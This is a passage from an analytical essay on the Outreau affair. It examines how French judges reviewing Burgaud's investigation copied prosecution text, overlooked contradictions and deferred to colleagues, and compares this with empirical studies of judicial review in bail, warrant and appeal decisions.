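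Lacombe copied on a much larger scale when he closed the investigation. His order of 13 March ran to 93 pages and followed the prosecutor's submissions of 6 March almost exactly, including the typing errors. The prosecutor had typed *nomination* instead of *domination* when accusing a suspect of a will to dominate, and Lacombe's order has the same mistake. Both documents also accused Franck Lavier of raping several children between September 1998 and May 2000, including a son who was not born until August 2000. The appeal chamber later corrected this.

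Lacombe denied that this was copying and pasting. He told the commission that he had adopted the prosecutor's analysis in full wherever he agreed with it. He did depart from it over Odile Marécaux, sending her to trial for rape although the prosecutor wanted to drop the charges of rape and sexual assault against her. So he had given at least part of the document some thought. But he cannot have checked the Lavier passage carefully, or he would have noticed the child's date of birth.

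Odile Mondineu-Hederer, who presided over the Paris appeal trial, estimated that investigating judges copied the prosecutor's text in 95% of cases. Her figure was an impression, not a count, but it suggests that Lacombe was following common practice.

Copying could also preserve a distortion. In June 2001, a social worker told police that, according to local talk, Alain Marécaux had shaved off his goatee and moustache. His hairdresser later told them that the beard had rounded the lower part of his face, but that anyone who knew him could easily recognise him. In his final submissions, the prosecutor, Lesigne, treated the shaving as a sign of guilt. He claimed that Marécaux had tried to change his appearance and that, according to the hairdresser, this had substantially altered the shape of his face. Lacombe reproduced the passage unchanged. Lesigne later conceded only that the wording was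 inappropriate.

A judge therefore had a text ready to use if he agreed with the prosecutor, but had to write his own if he disagreed. Using the ready text must have been tempting under a heavy workload. Jocelyne Rubantel, the other detention judge, complained that parliament had begun to require reasons even for a refusal to jail someone, and that those reasons gave the prosecutor a basis for an appeal.

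### The European standard and Pierre Martel's complaint

French judges already had clear guidance on reasons of this kind. In *Letellier v. France* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights found that France had violated a woman's right to trial within a reasonable time or release pending trial. French courts had held her for two years and nine months on suspicion of arranging her husband's murder. An investigating judge had released her after less than six months, but an appeal chamber sent her back to prison a month later.

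They held that reasonable suspicion is always necessary for detention but is not enough after a certain time. The risk of pressure on witnesses may fade as an investigation proceeds, and a court cannot infer a risk of flight from the possible sentence alone. Public order can justify detention only if facts show that release would actually disturb it. They also told the French appeal judges that their reasons should have been more specific and "less stereotyped". Letellier was later convicted, so the standard does not depend on whether the prisoner turns out to be innocent.

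The detention judge's order of 4 June 2002 on Mourmand, who had been in prison for well over a year, would probably have failed this test. The judge inferred a risk of flight from the possible sentence, which was not enough by itself, and from Mourmand's denial. He called Mourmand's guarantees that he would appear for trial clearly insufficient, but did not explain why in the passages that Houillon quotes. On public order, he cited the offence and the media attention, but no fact about what would happen if Mourmand went home. The rest of the order may have been more specific, but the quoted reasons would have fitted almost any suspect in the case who denied the accusations.

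In *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights made the rule stricter by requiring judges to give relevant and sufficient reasons, in addition to suspicion, from the first detention order. The Moldovan courts had failed because their reasons were "stereotyped and abstract" and they had not tried to show how the grounds applied to the defendant. This ruling came too late for the Outreau judges, but *Letellier* had been in force for ten years when the first suspects went to prison. Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the court, argues that the earlier rulings had little effect on national practice because they did not define precisely what counted as sufficient reasons or when judges had to start giving them.

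On 17 March 2004, Pierre Martel's lawyers took a very similar complaint about general reasons to the Cour de cassation, this time concerning the ground of public order. They also argued that the disturbance to public order had to exist at the time of the decision. The appeal chamber had written that detaining the main suspects had calmed the disturbance for the time being and that releasing one of them might revive it, which meant that calm could justify detention as much as unrest could.

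The chamber had mentioned the violence of the alleged acts, their repetition and the age of the children. All three concern the gravity of the offence, which the European judges had held insufficient in *Letellier*. The Cour de cassation nevertheless rejected the complaint, without identifying the facts that had satisfied it. By then, Martel had been in prison for two years and four months, and his trial was seven weeks away.

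## Explanations given by the magistrates and the inquiries

In February 2006, Fabrice Burgaud said to the parliamentary commission that nobody had told him at the time that he was on the wrong track, including the prosecutor, the prosecutor general and the appeal chamber. Houillon replied in his report for the Assemblée nationale that police officers, defence lawyers and the detention judge Maurice Marlière had warned Burgaud about parts of his work, but he conceded that neither the prosecution nor the appeal chamber had done so.

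The detention judges and the appeal chamber may have let the investigation continue for several reasons. They may have trusted a colleague, lacked time, believed the law barred them from examining the facts, or expected another judge to catch any mistake. The file may have been misleading, or their decisions may have been reasonable given what anyone knew then. To choose between these explanations, we first need to know what a careful reader could have found in the file.

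### Contradictions in the file

Houillon went through the file and found many statements and documents that undermined the accusations. These are the main ones:

| Person accused | Accusation | What the file also contained |
|---|---|---|
| Roselyne Godard | The Delay boys accused her in March 2001 | One boy said she had done nothing; another gave her the wrong husband and six children (she had one) |
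| Roselyne Godard | Grenon described her crimes in detail in September 2001 | In June, Grenon had said that she fell out with the Delays long before Godard began visiting them |
| Daniel Legrand (father) | Grenon said he had come to her home and threatened her | She had earlier described three strangers, who looked nothing like him |
| Daniel Legrand (father) | Three adults said he had abused the children, in 1998 among other years | None of them remembered the large cyst that deformed his face until October 1998 |
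| Pierre Martel | One boy picked out a photograph of a child as Martel's son | Martel's two children were both over twenty |
| Pierre Martel | The same boy said Martel had abused his brother on Mother's Day 2000 | Martel had spent the whole day at a golf competition, as police confirmed in 2002 |
| Odile Marécaux | She had raped one of the boys in November 1998 | A doctor who examined him on 6 January 1999 found no clinical sign of abuse |
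| Jean-Marc Couvelard | Several children said he had raped them | He was so severely disabled that he could not speak or dress himself |

The medical certificate is probably weaker evidence than Houillon suggests. He cites an opinion that such injuries heal in less than six weeks. Six weeks before the examination was 25 November, so the certificate proves little about an assault earlier that month. Children who really have been abused can also get names and dates wrong, so a judge who rejected every muddled account would leave many abusers free.

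The accusation against Couvelard is much harder to explain. One psychiatrist examined him in March 2001, on the day police tried to question him, and two more examined him in June. His mother telephoned Burgaud to ask him to meet her son. By her account, Burgaud threatened to send the police if she did not take her son to the second examination, then hung up. Burgaud never charged Couvelard. When the investigation closed, the prosecutor and Burgaud's successor, Cyril Lacombe, wanted to drop the case against Couvelard because of his mental condition, not because the evidence was poor. They therefore never had to ask why several children had accused a man who almost certainly could not have done what they described.

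The record of Badaoui's interview with Burgaud on 27 August 2001 should also have worried anyone who read it, because it showed that the main adult witness had already organised one false accusation. She admitted lying to social workers in December 1998, when she told them that a man of about fifty had abused one of her sons. She had invented the story and made her children repeat it to protect her husband. In the same interview, she accused the two Daniel Legrands for the first time.

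The photograph albums were also in the file. The first albums police showed the Delay boys contained only suspects, so anyone the boys picked out would be a suspect. Didier Wallet, a police captain with twenty years' experience, agreed that this was not normal practice and said Burgaud had asked for it. Badaoui identified Odile Marécaux from a page of four women, and the other three lived on or near Badaoui's estate.

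A careful reader could therefore have seen that the accusers were unreliable. This would have been easier for someone reading the whole file. A judge deciding on one detention had no particular reason to compare Martel's alibi with what Grenon had said about Godard. But the appeal chamber had to consider all the suspects together when it sent the case to trial in 2003, and by then it had access to every item in the table.

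### The invented murder

Badaoui confirmed a murder that the younger Daniel Legrand had invented, which was the judges' clearest warning about her. Legrand had also sent his letter to the television channel France 3, which reported it although the police had asked it not to. On 9 January 2002, the prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, added the alleged murder to Burgaud's investigation.

Nobody in Belgium had reported such a girl missing, and Legrand withdrew the story on 19 February. By 1 March a French officer, Franck Devulder, had told the Belgian police that it was invented. They wrote that Badaoui answered yes to everything she was asked, that nobody could rely on her statements, and that the children had begun to invent things after so many interviews. The Belgian prosecutor in Ypres sent this document to France on 18 March, and it went into the file.

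A month later, on 19 April, Burgaud split the alleged murder from the main case (*disjonction*). This was legally an administrative step, so nobody could appeal it. The defence lost access to the papers on the murder, which were its best evidence that Badaoui would confirm an invented crime. The motive for the split is unproven. William Julié, one of the defence lawyers, accused Burgaud and the prosecution of agreeing on it to protect the main case. Houillon thinks Burgaud may have done it partly because he wanted to finish quickly, having learned that month that he was moving to a post in Paris.

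Burgaud knew about Legrand's retraction from the day Legrand made it, and the prosecutor consulted the file often. The detention judges could in principle have read the retraction in the main file for two months before the split. Afterwards the retraction was harder to find, but the Belgian police document stayed in the main file. Lacombe had read that document by 4 September 2002, when he referred to it in refusing to hear Devulder as a witness. The appeal chamber upheld his refusal on 25 October, so it too had reason to look at the document, eight months before it sent the case to trial. The split harmed the defence, but it does not excuse these later decisions.

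### What the written record left out

The reviewers read summaries of what people had said to Burgaud. He wrote down each question and answer and had his clerk copy them into the official record. The clerk's signature certified that the record was accurate, but Patrick Duval, Burgaud's clerk from May 2001 to February 2002, took no notes of his own. Another clerk, Nicole Frémy-Walczak, said the transcription was not word for word and Burgaud generally grouped two or three questions together with their answers.

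A question left out of the record may explain how the Legrands entered the case. In the record of 27 August 2001, Burgaud asks Badaoui where in Belgium her children went, and her answer runs for thirty-three lines without interruption. In the middle, she says that the owner "is indeed called" (*s'appelle bien*) Daniel Legrand, as if somebody had just asked her to confirm the name. She did not know the Legrands. Burgaud firmly denied suggesting the name and said that Badaoui had earlier spoken of a "Dada" or "Dany". Houillon could not settle the matter, and a judge at Douai who noticed the odd phrase would have had no way to settle it either.

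Karine Duchochois's lawyer complained about a more important omission. The lawyer had heard Badaoui date the rapes to November and December 1999, after Duchochois had left Outreau, but the record gave only the year. Burgaud replied that nobody else in the room had heard Badaoui name those months.

So the file was one-sided in ways that a reader could not fully correct. But it recorded some of Burgaud's leading questions, and in these passages a reader can see him repairing the accusation. In September 2001 he asked Grenon whether the men who had threatened her weren't Daniel Legrand. She said she knew nobody of that name, but shortly afterwards described him as the organiser of everything. In June 2002, after the elder Legrand's lawyer had raised the cyst, Burgaud asked Badaoui to confirm that the abuse in 1998 had taken place after the operation. She agreed and added that Legrand had stayed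 away from 1997 until late 1998, a gap she had never mentioned before.

### Following the previous judge

Houillon gives much of the blame to what he calls *suivisme judiciaire* (roughly, judges following one another), in which a magistrate who takes over a case confirms the predecessor's position out of intellectual comfort or lack of time. This is hard to prove, because two judges who agree may each have thought the matter through. The best evidence that it happened is Lacombe's first day of work on the case.

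Lacombe became investigating judge on 3 September 2002. The next day he rejected a long list of requests from Alain Marécaux's lawyer, including requests for a complete photograph album and Marécaux's work diaries from 1995 and 1996. The diaries might have shown that Badaoui was wrong about when Marécaux had dealt with her family as a bailiff. Lacombe wrote that they had probably been destroyed, so there was no need for another search. He thought the lawyer wanted more photographs of Marécaux only to delay the investigation, although Marécaux was in prison and had no obvious reason to want a delay.

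French courts had no organised handover between investigating judges. Lacombe said he had met Burgaud before taking over, but that they had spoken little about Outreau. Houillon doubts that anyone could have mastered such a complicated file between late August and 4 September.

Lacombe also refused a request from Sandrine Lavier's lawyer for separate confrontations with each of her three adult accusers. The lawyer argued that Grenon and Delplanque agreed with whatever Badaoui said. Lacombe answered that Burgaud had already ruled on such a request in March and that nothing new had happened since. That would justify the refusal if Burgaud had ruled correctly, but the lawyer disputed this, and a new judge who asks only whether anything has changed will keep his predecessor's mistakes.

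Little in the magistrates' working lives discouraged this. Burgaud was in his first post, and the more senior investigating judge at Boulogne had only a year's experience. Odile Mondineu-Hederer, who presided over the Paris trial, said that in a small court a young investigating judge turns to the prosecutor for advice. Murielle Moine, one of Burgaud's clerks, thought his predecessor had been able to resist Lesigne but that Burgaud was not sure enough of himself. Lesigne described their relations as entirely normal. During the investigation he never appealed against one of Burgaud's orders or asked him for further inquiries.

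Jean-Amédée Lathoud, then prosecutor general at Douai, regretted that prosecutors had so few chances to discuss difficult cases critically together. He told the commission that they had gone wrong because they lacked critical thinking and a method for analysing events.

Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage, a law professor, told the commission that reviewing judges elsewhere in Europe also approve almost everything that prosecutors or police ask for. She said this is because the judges usually check only whether a measure is lawful, not whether it is wise, and because they trust colleagues who know the file better. If she is right, replacing Burgaud or Lacombe with stronger personalities would have had only a limited effect.

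### Lack of time and legal limits

The appeal chamber's workload left its judges very little time for each detention ruling, which probably explains much of their routine work. It explains the decision of July 2003 less well, because the chamber then had nearly four weeks. Lacombe had six months between taking over the case and closing the investigation, and still signed a near copy of the prosecutor's text.

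Burgaud was short of time partly because he wanted to finish before he left. From mid-June 2002 he rejected every request for further investigation. On 7 August he sent the parties medical reports on two of the children and gave them ten days to comment. He told them the same day that the investigation was complete.

Marlière told the commission that a detention judge had no authority over the investigation, so he could only offer Burgaud a personal opinion. He had been an investigating judge himself, and he told Burgaud that he disagreed with putting a suspect in front of all three accusers at once, but Burgaud carried on as before.

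It was true that he could not order separate confrontations, but the law did allow him to refuse a detention, and he released Christian Godard after reading factual arguments in a defence brief. If he doubted the method that had produced the evidence, he could have given that evidence less weight each time Burgaud asked him to keep somebody in prison. The limits on his powers can explain why he did not correct the investigation, but not why his doubts had so little effect on his own decisions.

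### Relying on other judges

Marlière also pointed out that the appeal chamber had approved the group confrontations. Burgaud similarly said that the chamber had never told him he was wrong. Both men were reassured by the chamber's decisions, but the chamber had only the record Burgaud had made. If Éric Dupond-Moretti was right about appeal chambers, the chamber's members in turn expected the jury to decide the doubtful cases.

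The chamber's president, Didier Beauvais, seems to have seen the danger. According to information the justice ministry gave Houillon, he raised the idea of a second investigating judge with Burgaud in the spring of 2002, because the case had grown so large and needed more than one point of view. Burgaud answered that he had regular discussions with the prosecution. The president of the Boulogne court made a similar suggestion in May. Lathoud said he had also suggested a second judge, by telephone through Lesigne, and had heard that Burgaud did not want one. Burgaud remained the only investigating judge, and Beauvais's chamber continued to review detentions based on his work alone.

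Lathoud's office did not follow the case closely either. Lesigne sent it fourteen reports between June 2001 and March 2003, but only five dealt with the substance, and apparently none of those five was written between January and mid-December 2002. During those months, Legrand withdrew his story, the Belgian police recorded their doubts, and François-Xavier Masson, the head of the French police inquiry, reported that he could not confirm that a ring existed.

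### Were the decisions reasonable at the time?

The magistrates deserve a fair hearing on this point, because everybody who judges them now knows the ending. Real abuse had taken place. Several children had described it, and three adults who admitted taking part accused the others. Similar crimes were also familiar to the courts. A president of the appeal chamber said at Burgaud's disciplinary hearing that it had dealt with other sexual abuse cases before Outreau, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale. (He had cited only two.)

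The expert evidence did little to help the judges tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Psychiatrists found no traits typical of sexual abusers in any of the eighteen people under investigation, including the Delays, who were guilty.

These arguments are fairly strong for many of the 2001 decisions, but they do not cover all of them. Burgaud charged Roselyne Godard in April 2001, and she went to prison, although no adult had accused her and the boys' accounts of her disagreed on almost everything.

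By the spring of 2002, people working on the case had begun to doubt it, so it is much harder to argue that the magistrates were still acting reasonably. Christian Godard said that the officers who arrested him that February told him they no longer believed in the big Outreau case. Masson had concluded early on that if the police kept listening to Badaoui, half of Outreau would be accused and the other half would be victims. He urged Burgaud to stop arresting everyone the accusers named.

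Lesigne told the commission that from 2002 he had sensed the children going completely off course. They would meet somebody in a supermarket or a police station and identify that person as an abuser. He discussed this with Burgaud, and as a result they did not charge a number of people. But he applied his doubts only to new suspects, and continued to support the detention of people whom the same children had helped to put in prison. By one lawyer's count, about a dozen people whom the children or adults had accused did not appear in the most complete photograph album.

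### What the trials added

*Présentation : Le phénomène Outreau*, a study of the commission's hearings, distinguishes the transcribed speech of the investigation from the adversarial speech of the courtroom. Anyone reading the file could see what Burgaud had asked Badaoui to confirm, but not how she would respond when defence lawyers questioned her in front of the people she had accused. Two of the four guilty adults withdrew accusations only at the trial, but many of the contradictions that the lawyers could put to the witnesses had been in the file for two years.

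Even so, the Saint-Omer court convicted six people whom the Paris court later cleared. At the time, French assize courts did not have to explain their verdicts, so no judgment gives the reasons. But the jurors did not hear everything that might have helped them. Blandine Lejeune, a defence lawyer, said that when she and her colleagues raised the invented murder, they were told the matter was still under investigation. Thierry Delay was still formally a suspect in the murder case when she testified in January 2006.

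The jurors did not hear Masson either. Lesigne, who prosecuted the case at Saint-Omer himself, explained that the prosecutor general wanted courts to hear officers who had worked on the ground. Lathoud denied giving him any instruction. But he had written to the justice minister in June 2004 that the prosecution had not called Masson because of the "particularly cautious and subjective" conclusions of his report. Lesigne replied, fairly, that the defence could also have called Masson.

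In Paris, Masson testified, but the case was also presented by a different prosecutor, Yves Jannier, and the court knew how badly the first trial had gone for the prosecution. We therefore cannot tell how much difference Masson's testimony made. Hearing witnesses in person exposed errors that years of written review had missed, but the Saint-Omer court also heard witnesses in person and still convicted innocent people.

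### Disciplinary outcomes

The justice ministry's inspectorate investigated the magistrates' conduct separately. Éric Raoult, a deputy, complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 100299* that the inspectorate had found no fault or error by Burgaud, which he thought looked like magistrates protecting one another. When a deputy spoke of serious failings by the prosecutor and the investigating judge, Pascal Clément, the justice minister, told the Assemblée nationale that he had asked the Conseil supérieur de la magistrature, which disciplines judges, to determine whether there had been a disciplinary fault.

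The council reprimanded Burgaud on 24 April 2009. AFP's *French judge rapped over child sex trial fiasco* (2009) called this the lightest possible sanction. The Conseil supérieur de la magistrature's *Rapport d'activité 2009* (2010) summarises the decision without naming him. The council held that it could not judge an investigating judge's reasoning after the event, but could punish a marked lack of rigour that harmed an investigation. It found that Burgaud's lapses together amounted to a disciplinary offence, though none did on its own. It did not find that he had lacked impartiality or loyalty, or failed to respect people's dignity.

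Burgaud's lawyer called the reprimand political, while Karine Duchochois, Dominique Wiel and Alain Marécaux could not understand why there was no real punishment, according to INA's *Justice Burgaud is not sanctioned by the Superior Judicial Council*. Rudy Salles, a deputy, also complained in the Assemblée nationale about the lack of real punishment.

The judges who had reviewed Burgaud's work were even less likely to be disciplined. In December 2006, the Conseil supérieur de la magistrature stated that a judge's decisions lay outside disciplinary law unless the judge had grossly and systematically exceeded his powers. This rule mattered because a judge who could be punished for a ruling would be open to pressure. The Conseil added that members of a panel could not be punished in any case, because nobody could release them from their oath to keep their deliberations secret. The secrecy of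 deliberations fully protected the appeal chamber's rulings, and the general rule on judges' decisions also protected the detention judges' orders.

After the Outreau inquiry, Parliament tried to widen the definition of a disciplinary offence to include serious and deliberate breaches of essential procedural safeguards. The Conseil constitutionnel struck the clause down in March 2007 because it did not first require a final court decision establishing the breach. Even with that requirement, the clause would hardly have applied to the Outreau reviewers, since the higher courts had mostly upheld their detention orders.

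## What studies show about people who review another's conclusion

Reviewing judges in other countries also uphold most of the requests and decisions that reach them. Researchers have measured this share, called the confirmation rate, and tried to explain why it is so high. The possible reasons are much the same as in Outreau: deference, lack of time, a one-sided file and a narrow legal remit. Few studies examine professional judges at work, and most come from legal systems unlike the French one, so they can make an explanation of Outreau more or less plausible but cannot prove it.

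### Bail courts that followed earlier decisions

By the time a suspect in England comes before a bail court, the police, the prosecution and often another panel of magistrates have already made decisions about him. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), the psychologist Mandeep Dhami tested whether courts defer to these earlier decisions. She compared two ways of predicting the bail decisions of two courts. The first assumed that the court weighed all the relevant information, as due process requires. The second was a simple rule that relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous panel had decided.

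The simple rule predicted the decisions better in both courts, and Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck". Agreement alone would not show deference, because two officials who look at the same facts will often agree independently. But Dhami also found that the earlier decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case, which makes independent agreement a less likely explanation.

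Her other research on magistrates, which used both real and hypothetical cases, found that they generally decided quickly and looked at only a small part of the available information. The rule that best described their decisions was "non-compensatory", meaning that one factor can settle the decision and the others cannot outweigh it. For instance, if the prosecutor's opposition to bail settles it, offering a good address does not help the suspect.

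Two courts are a small sample, and a rule that predicts a judge's decisions may not be the one the judge has in mind. Dhami may also have missed features of the cases that influenced both the police and the court. Still, her results are good evidence that courts can defer to earlier decisions even when their job is to decide afresh.

Karine Duchochois's case fits this pattern, since the deputy prosecutor had opposed her detention. Aurélie Grenon's case does not, because the detention judge freed her against Burgaud's opinion. Some of Dhami's magistrates granted bail without conditions when information about a suspect was missing, whereas in Outreau the lack of physical evidence seldom helped anyone get released.

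### Three minutes for a search warrant

The largest study of this kind of review examined American search warrants. Police who want to search a home or phone normally have to submit a sworn statement, called an affidavit, to a judge. The judge should approve the search only if there is "probable cause", roughly a reasonable basis for believing it will turn up evidence of a crime.

In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley examined 33,465 warrant applications that officers in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them. The computer system recorded when a judge first opened each application and when the judge decided it, so the researchers could measure review time separately from waiting time. Excluding withdrawn applications, the judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

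| Outcome | Applications | Quickest quarter took at most | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 1 min 37 s | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 4 min 15 s | 6 min 54 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 1 min 31 s | 6 min 32 s |

These times are upper limits, because the clock kept running if the judge opened an application and then did something else. More than a tenth of the reviews took a minute or less. Judges spent hardly any longer on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where zero would mean no relationship. When the researchers controlled for other factors, ten extra words added about one second, a rate of 600 words a minute. The average adult reads non-fiction at 238. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed, or not read in full, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

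Some quick reviews have a harmless explanation. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had reported that one judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before allowing police to search a massage parlour. Court officials replied that a judge might already have read and denied an earlier version of an application, or that an officer might have filed several with the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without resubmissions and near-identical applications, and their results hardly changed. They also left out drink-driving cases, which are simple, and urgent because the alcohol in a suspect's blood is disappearing. The median approval time rose by only 21 seconds.

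The Utah Judiciary disputes the study, saying in a statement to KSL NewsRadio that the article contained inaccuracies and that its methods had problems. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how many of the applications deserved approval, which is a serious limitation. Officers may have learned what judges expect, and probable cause is a fairly low standard, so a careful judge might correctly approve nearly every application.

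To gauge the quality of the decisions, the researchers read 231 randomly chosen applications that judges had approved. They expected to find most of them justified and a few that should have been denied. Several had very thin grounds, or described what criminals of a certain type usually do without giving specific facts about the suspect. The researchers could not read the denied applications because the state agencies had not kept them. They can show that bad applications got through, but not how common this was across the state or how many bad ones the judges stopped.

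The judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. In principle a denial could be quicker, since a judge can stop reading once he finds something essential missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues think the difference fits judges who expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Paperwork may also explain part of it, since a judge who denied an application had to give a reason, while one who approved it could return a warrant that the system had mostly filled in. When Cyril Lacombe closed the Outreau investigation, he similarly had the prosecutor's text ready to adopt if he agreed.

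Judges reviewed warrants hastily before electronic filing, too. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which Richard Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings, which took a median of two minutes and twelve seconds. They also cite a study of nearly 250 drug warrants that judges in San Diego issued in 1998. Those warrants had standard wording where there should have been facts about the particular case, and a few judges had approved the vast majority of them.

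The Douai judges had more time than this but also much more to read. The Utah study supports the view that a reviewer with too little time will read selectively and usually approve. It does not show that the same judges would have decided differently with an hour for each application.

### Overloaded courts and deadlines

Bert Huang came closer to testing this in 2011, in work that de Figueiredo and colleagues summarise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, changes in deportation policy sent an unexpected wave of immigration cases to some American appeal courts. Huang studied the same courts' civil appeals, which were unrelated to immigration, and suggests that the overloaded judges began to find fewer problems in the trial courts' civil rulings.

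This is better evidence about the effect of workload than a comparison of busy and quiet courts, which may differ in many other ways. There was no obvious reason for civil trial judges to become more accurate just as the immigration cases arrived. More likely, the appeal judges examined the trial judges' rulings less closely, although the problems they let pass may have been minor.

Huang's result makes it more plausible that the appeal chamber's workload at Douai led it to uphold some detentions it would otherwise have questioned. That workload can come from unrelated cases, so a prisoner in the Outreau case could lose a proper review because other people in the region had appealed that week.

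The evidence on deadlines is less clear. In 2020, de Figueiredo and co-authors found that American judges with a deadline approaching decided faster and seemed to make more mistakes. In an unpublished 2023 paper, Jonathan Petkun also found that deadlines made judges faster, but his results on mistakes were mixed. The short limits for detention appeals in France must have hurried the Douai judges, but the limits themselves are not a proven cause of error.

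### Differences between reviewers

Some Utah judges approved nearly 100% of the requests they received, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. If good police work alone explained the state's high approval rate, these shares should have been similar. In one district, the slowest judges also took nine or ten times as long as the fastest.

These comparisons are less reliable because the courts did not assign applications to judges at random. Officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they often held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers saved their weaker applications for lenient judges, that practice would have lowered those judges' approval rates, so the real differences between judges may be even larger.

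Judges may also disagree about what the law requires. In a 1982 survey, 166 American judges said how certain they would have to be to find probable cause, and their answers ranged from 10% to 90%. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, the average was about 50%, again with wide variation. French judges had similar freedom over "public order". Houillon suggested that Roselyne Godard was released in August 2002 largely because different judges were sitting. This variation makes his suggestion seem more plausible, though the Utah figures cannot confirm it.

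Loyalty to former colleagues does not explain the Utah pattern well. Judges who had once been prosecutors were less likely than others to approve a warrant, with odds about 30% lower after the researchers allowed for other factors. Judges who had been criminal defence lawyers took over two minutes less on average to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues had expected former prosecutors to be the more lenient and the quicker, and they warn that neither result proves cause and effect. (They contradict themselves on whether former prosecutors were slower or slightly faster than other judges.)

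This may be because people who have prepared such applications know where the weaknesses are. But Maurice Marlière, a former investigating judge, objected to the group confrontations and still kept extending detentions. A reviewer's experience may therefore help him notice a fault without making him act on it.

The Utah study also contains some evidence against deference. Prosecutors or other government lawyers had checked some of the affidavits before the judge received them. If judges were less careful because a lawyer had already checked an affidavit, they should have decided those applications more quickly. Among approved applications, there was no significant difference. When the researchers included denied and withdrawn applications, judges took almost two minutes longer on those a lawyer had checked. However, lawyers probably become involved mostly in complicated cases, which take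 longer to read anyway, so these averages may hide some deference.

### Evidence from one side

A judge who reviews a warrant application normally hears only from the police, because a suspect who knew about the search could hide the evidence. Some judges and magistrates in Virginia took this as a reason to trust the police. In comments from the late 1970s, which de Figueiredo and colleagues quote, they argued that a magistrate should generally sign the warrant because the police knew the facts best and a judge would examine the case properly if it came to trial.

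A magistrate may sign a doubtful warrant because a trial judge will look at it later. Éric Dupond-Moretti suspected French appeal chambers of much the same reasoning. It is sound only if the later check works, and defendants in the United States seldom use that check successfully. Peter Nardulli's 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties found that defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69% of all cases. Many of the searches were presumably lawful, so these figures don't measure how many unlawful searches went uncorrected. But a magistrate who relies on the later check is probably expecting too much of it.

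A judge who wrongly approves a search is unlikely to find out. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded from conversations with judges that the courts have no routine way of telling a judge whether the police found what they were looking for. The detention judges at Boulogne had even less chance to learn from their mistakes. They heard when the appeal chamber upheld their decisions, but nobody could show that a prisoner was innocent until the trial. By then, some of those decisions were three years old.

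In experiments published in 1983, the German legal scholar Bernd Schünemann found that judges who had read the investigation file before the trial convicted more often than judges who had not. Psychologists would call this a primacy effect, in which the first information people receive shapes how they understand the rest. A judge who reads the accusations first may treat later contradictions as details to explain away.

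Schünemann's finding supports the idea that a one-sided file misled the Outreau reviewers. But investigation files contain evidence as well as the investigators' opinions, so judges who had read one might have convicted more often because they knew more. Their higher conviction rate is a fault only if the extra convictions were wrong. Schünemann's judges were also deciding guilt after a trial, whereas Marlière and the Douai judges were deciding on detention, mostly from documents.

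One way to separate the two effects would be to compare reviewers who know the first investigator's conclusion with reviewers who see the same evidence but not the conclusion. In ordinary work, hiding the conclusion until the reviewer has reached a view is called blind verification. Neither the Utah study nor Dhami's could make this comparison, because the judges in both knew what the police or prosecution wanted before deciding.

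In Outreau, too, hiding Burgaud's requests and the prosecutor's submissions might have made the judges think harder about the evidence, but it would not have been enough, because Burgaud had also written the records of the interviews. If he left something important out of them, a blind reviewer would have missed it too. This would be a shared-file error, one that all the reviewers miss because they read the same incomplete record.

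### Appeals by innocent people

One weakness of the warrant and bail studies is that nobody knows what the right decisions were. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) avoided this problem by studying people whom American courts had convicted and DNA tests later proved innocent. The University of Virginia (2007) described it as the first comprehensive inquiry into such cases, covering the first 200. We know these people should have won, so we can see whether the appeal judges noticed anything wrong.

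Before the DNA results came in, appeal courts reversed the convictions of 14% of these innocent defendants. Garrett found about the same reversal rate in comparable rape and murder cases, so the courts were apparently no more likely to overturn a conviction when the defendant was innocent. In one part of the study, he matched 121 of the innocent defendants, none of whom had faced the death penalty, with 121 others. According to the blog PoliSciData, the innocent group had one reversal fewer.

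The trials had gone wrong mainly because of mistaken eyewitnesses, faulty forensic evidence, unreliable informants and false confessions. Yet *Judging Innocence* also reports that few of the defendants challenged this evidence on appeal or claimed to be innocent, and the courts granted hardly any of these claims. Even when judges recognised that a trial had been unfair, they often treated the error as harmless, meaning that it had not affected the outcome. They did so for about a third of the innocent defendants, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *DNA Testing Marks Beginning of a New Civil Rights Movement*.

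A judge decides whether an error was harmless by looking at how strong the rest of the evidence is. This works badly when that evidence is also wrong. A mistaken witness can make a false confession look reliable, and the confession can then make a complaint about the witness look unimportant. The accusations in Outreau supported one another in a similar way. A judge who found a mistake in what one child had said about Pierre Martel could reassure himself that Badaoui and others had also accused Martel.

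Garrett's study mainly supports the explanation that reviewers have a narrow legal remit. American appeal judges focus on whether the trial followed the law and are reluctant to reconsider what the jury believed. The Cour de cassation was similarly limited when it rejected Martel's appeals. The explanation is weaker for the appeal chamber at Douai, which had much wider powers.

His sample probably makes the appeal courts look somewhat worse than they are. An innocent person who won an appeal and went free for good had little reason to seek a DNA test years later, so most such people are probably missing from the 200. Some of the defendants in the comparison group may also have been innocent. But these problems can hardly excuse the courts that, as the University of Virginia reports, refused relief even after DNA tests had proved innocence.

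### Repeated requests

Unlike the judges in these studies, the Outreau reviewers also considered the same detentions repeatedly. None of the studies measured whether a judge who has refused one request finds it harder to grant the next, or whether a judge new to the case would be more likely to change the decision. For the prisoners who stayed in detention until May 2004, such effects may have mattered more than how carefully any single judge read the file.

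The closest comparison to Dominique Wiel's repeated applications for release is with Utah officers who resubmitted failed search warrant applications. About 10% of applications failed at first, because a judge denied them or the officer withdrew them, and roughly 70% of these were later approved. Officers submitted one of them seventeen times. So reviewers do change their minds, but the officers could add missing facts or narrow the search before reapplying. Wiel applied far more often, but he had no means of carrying out the inquiries that might have cleared him.

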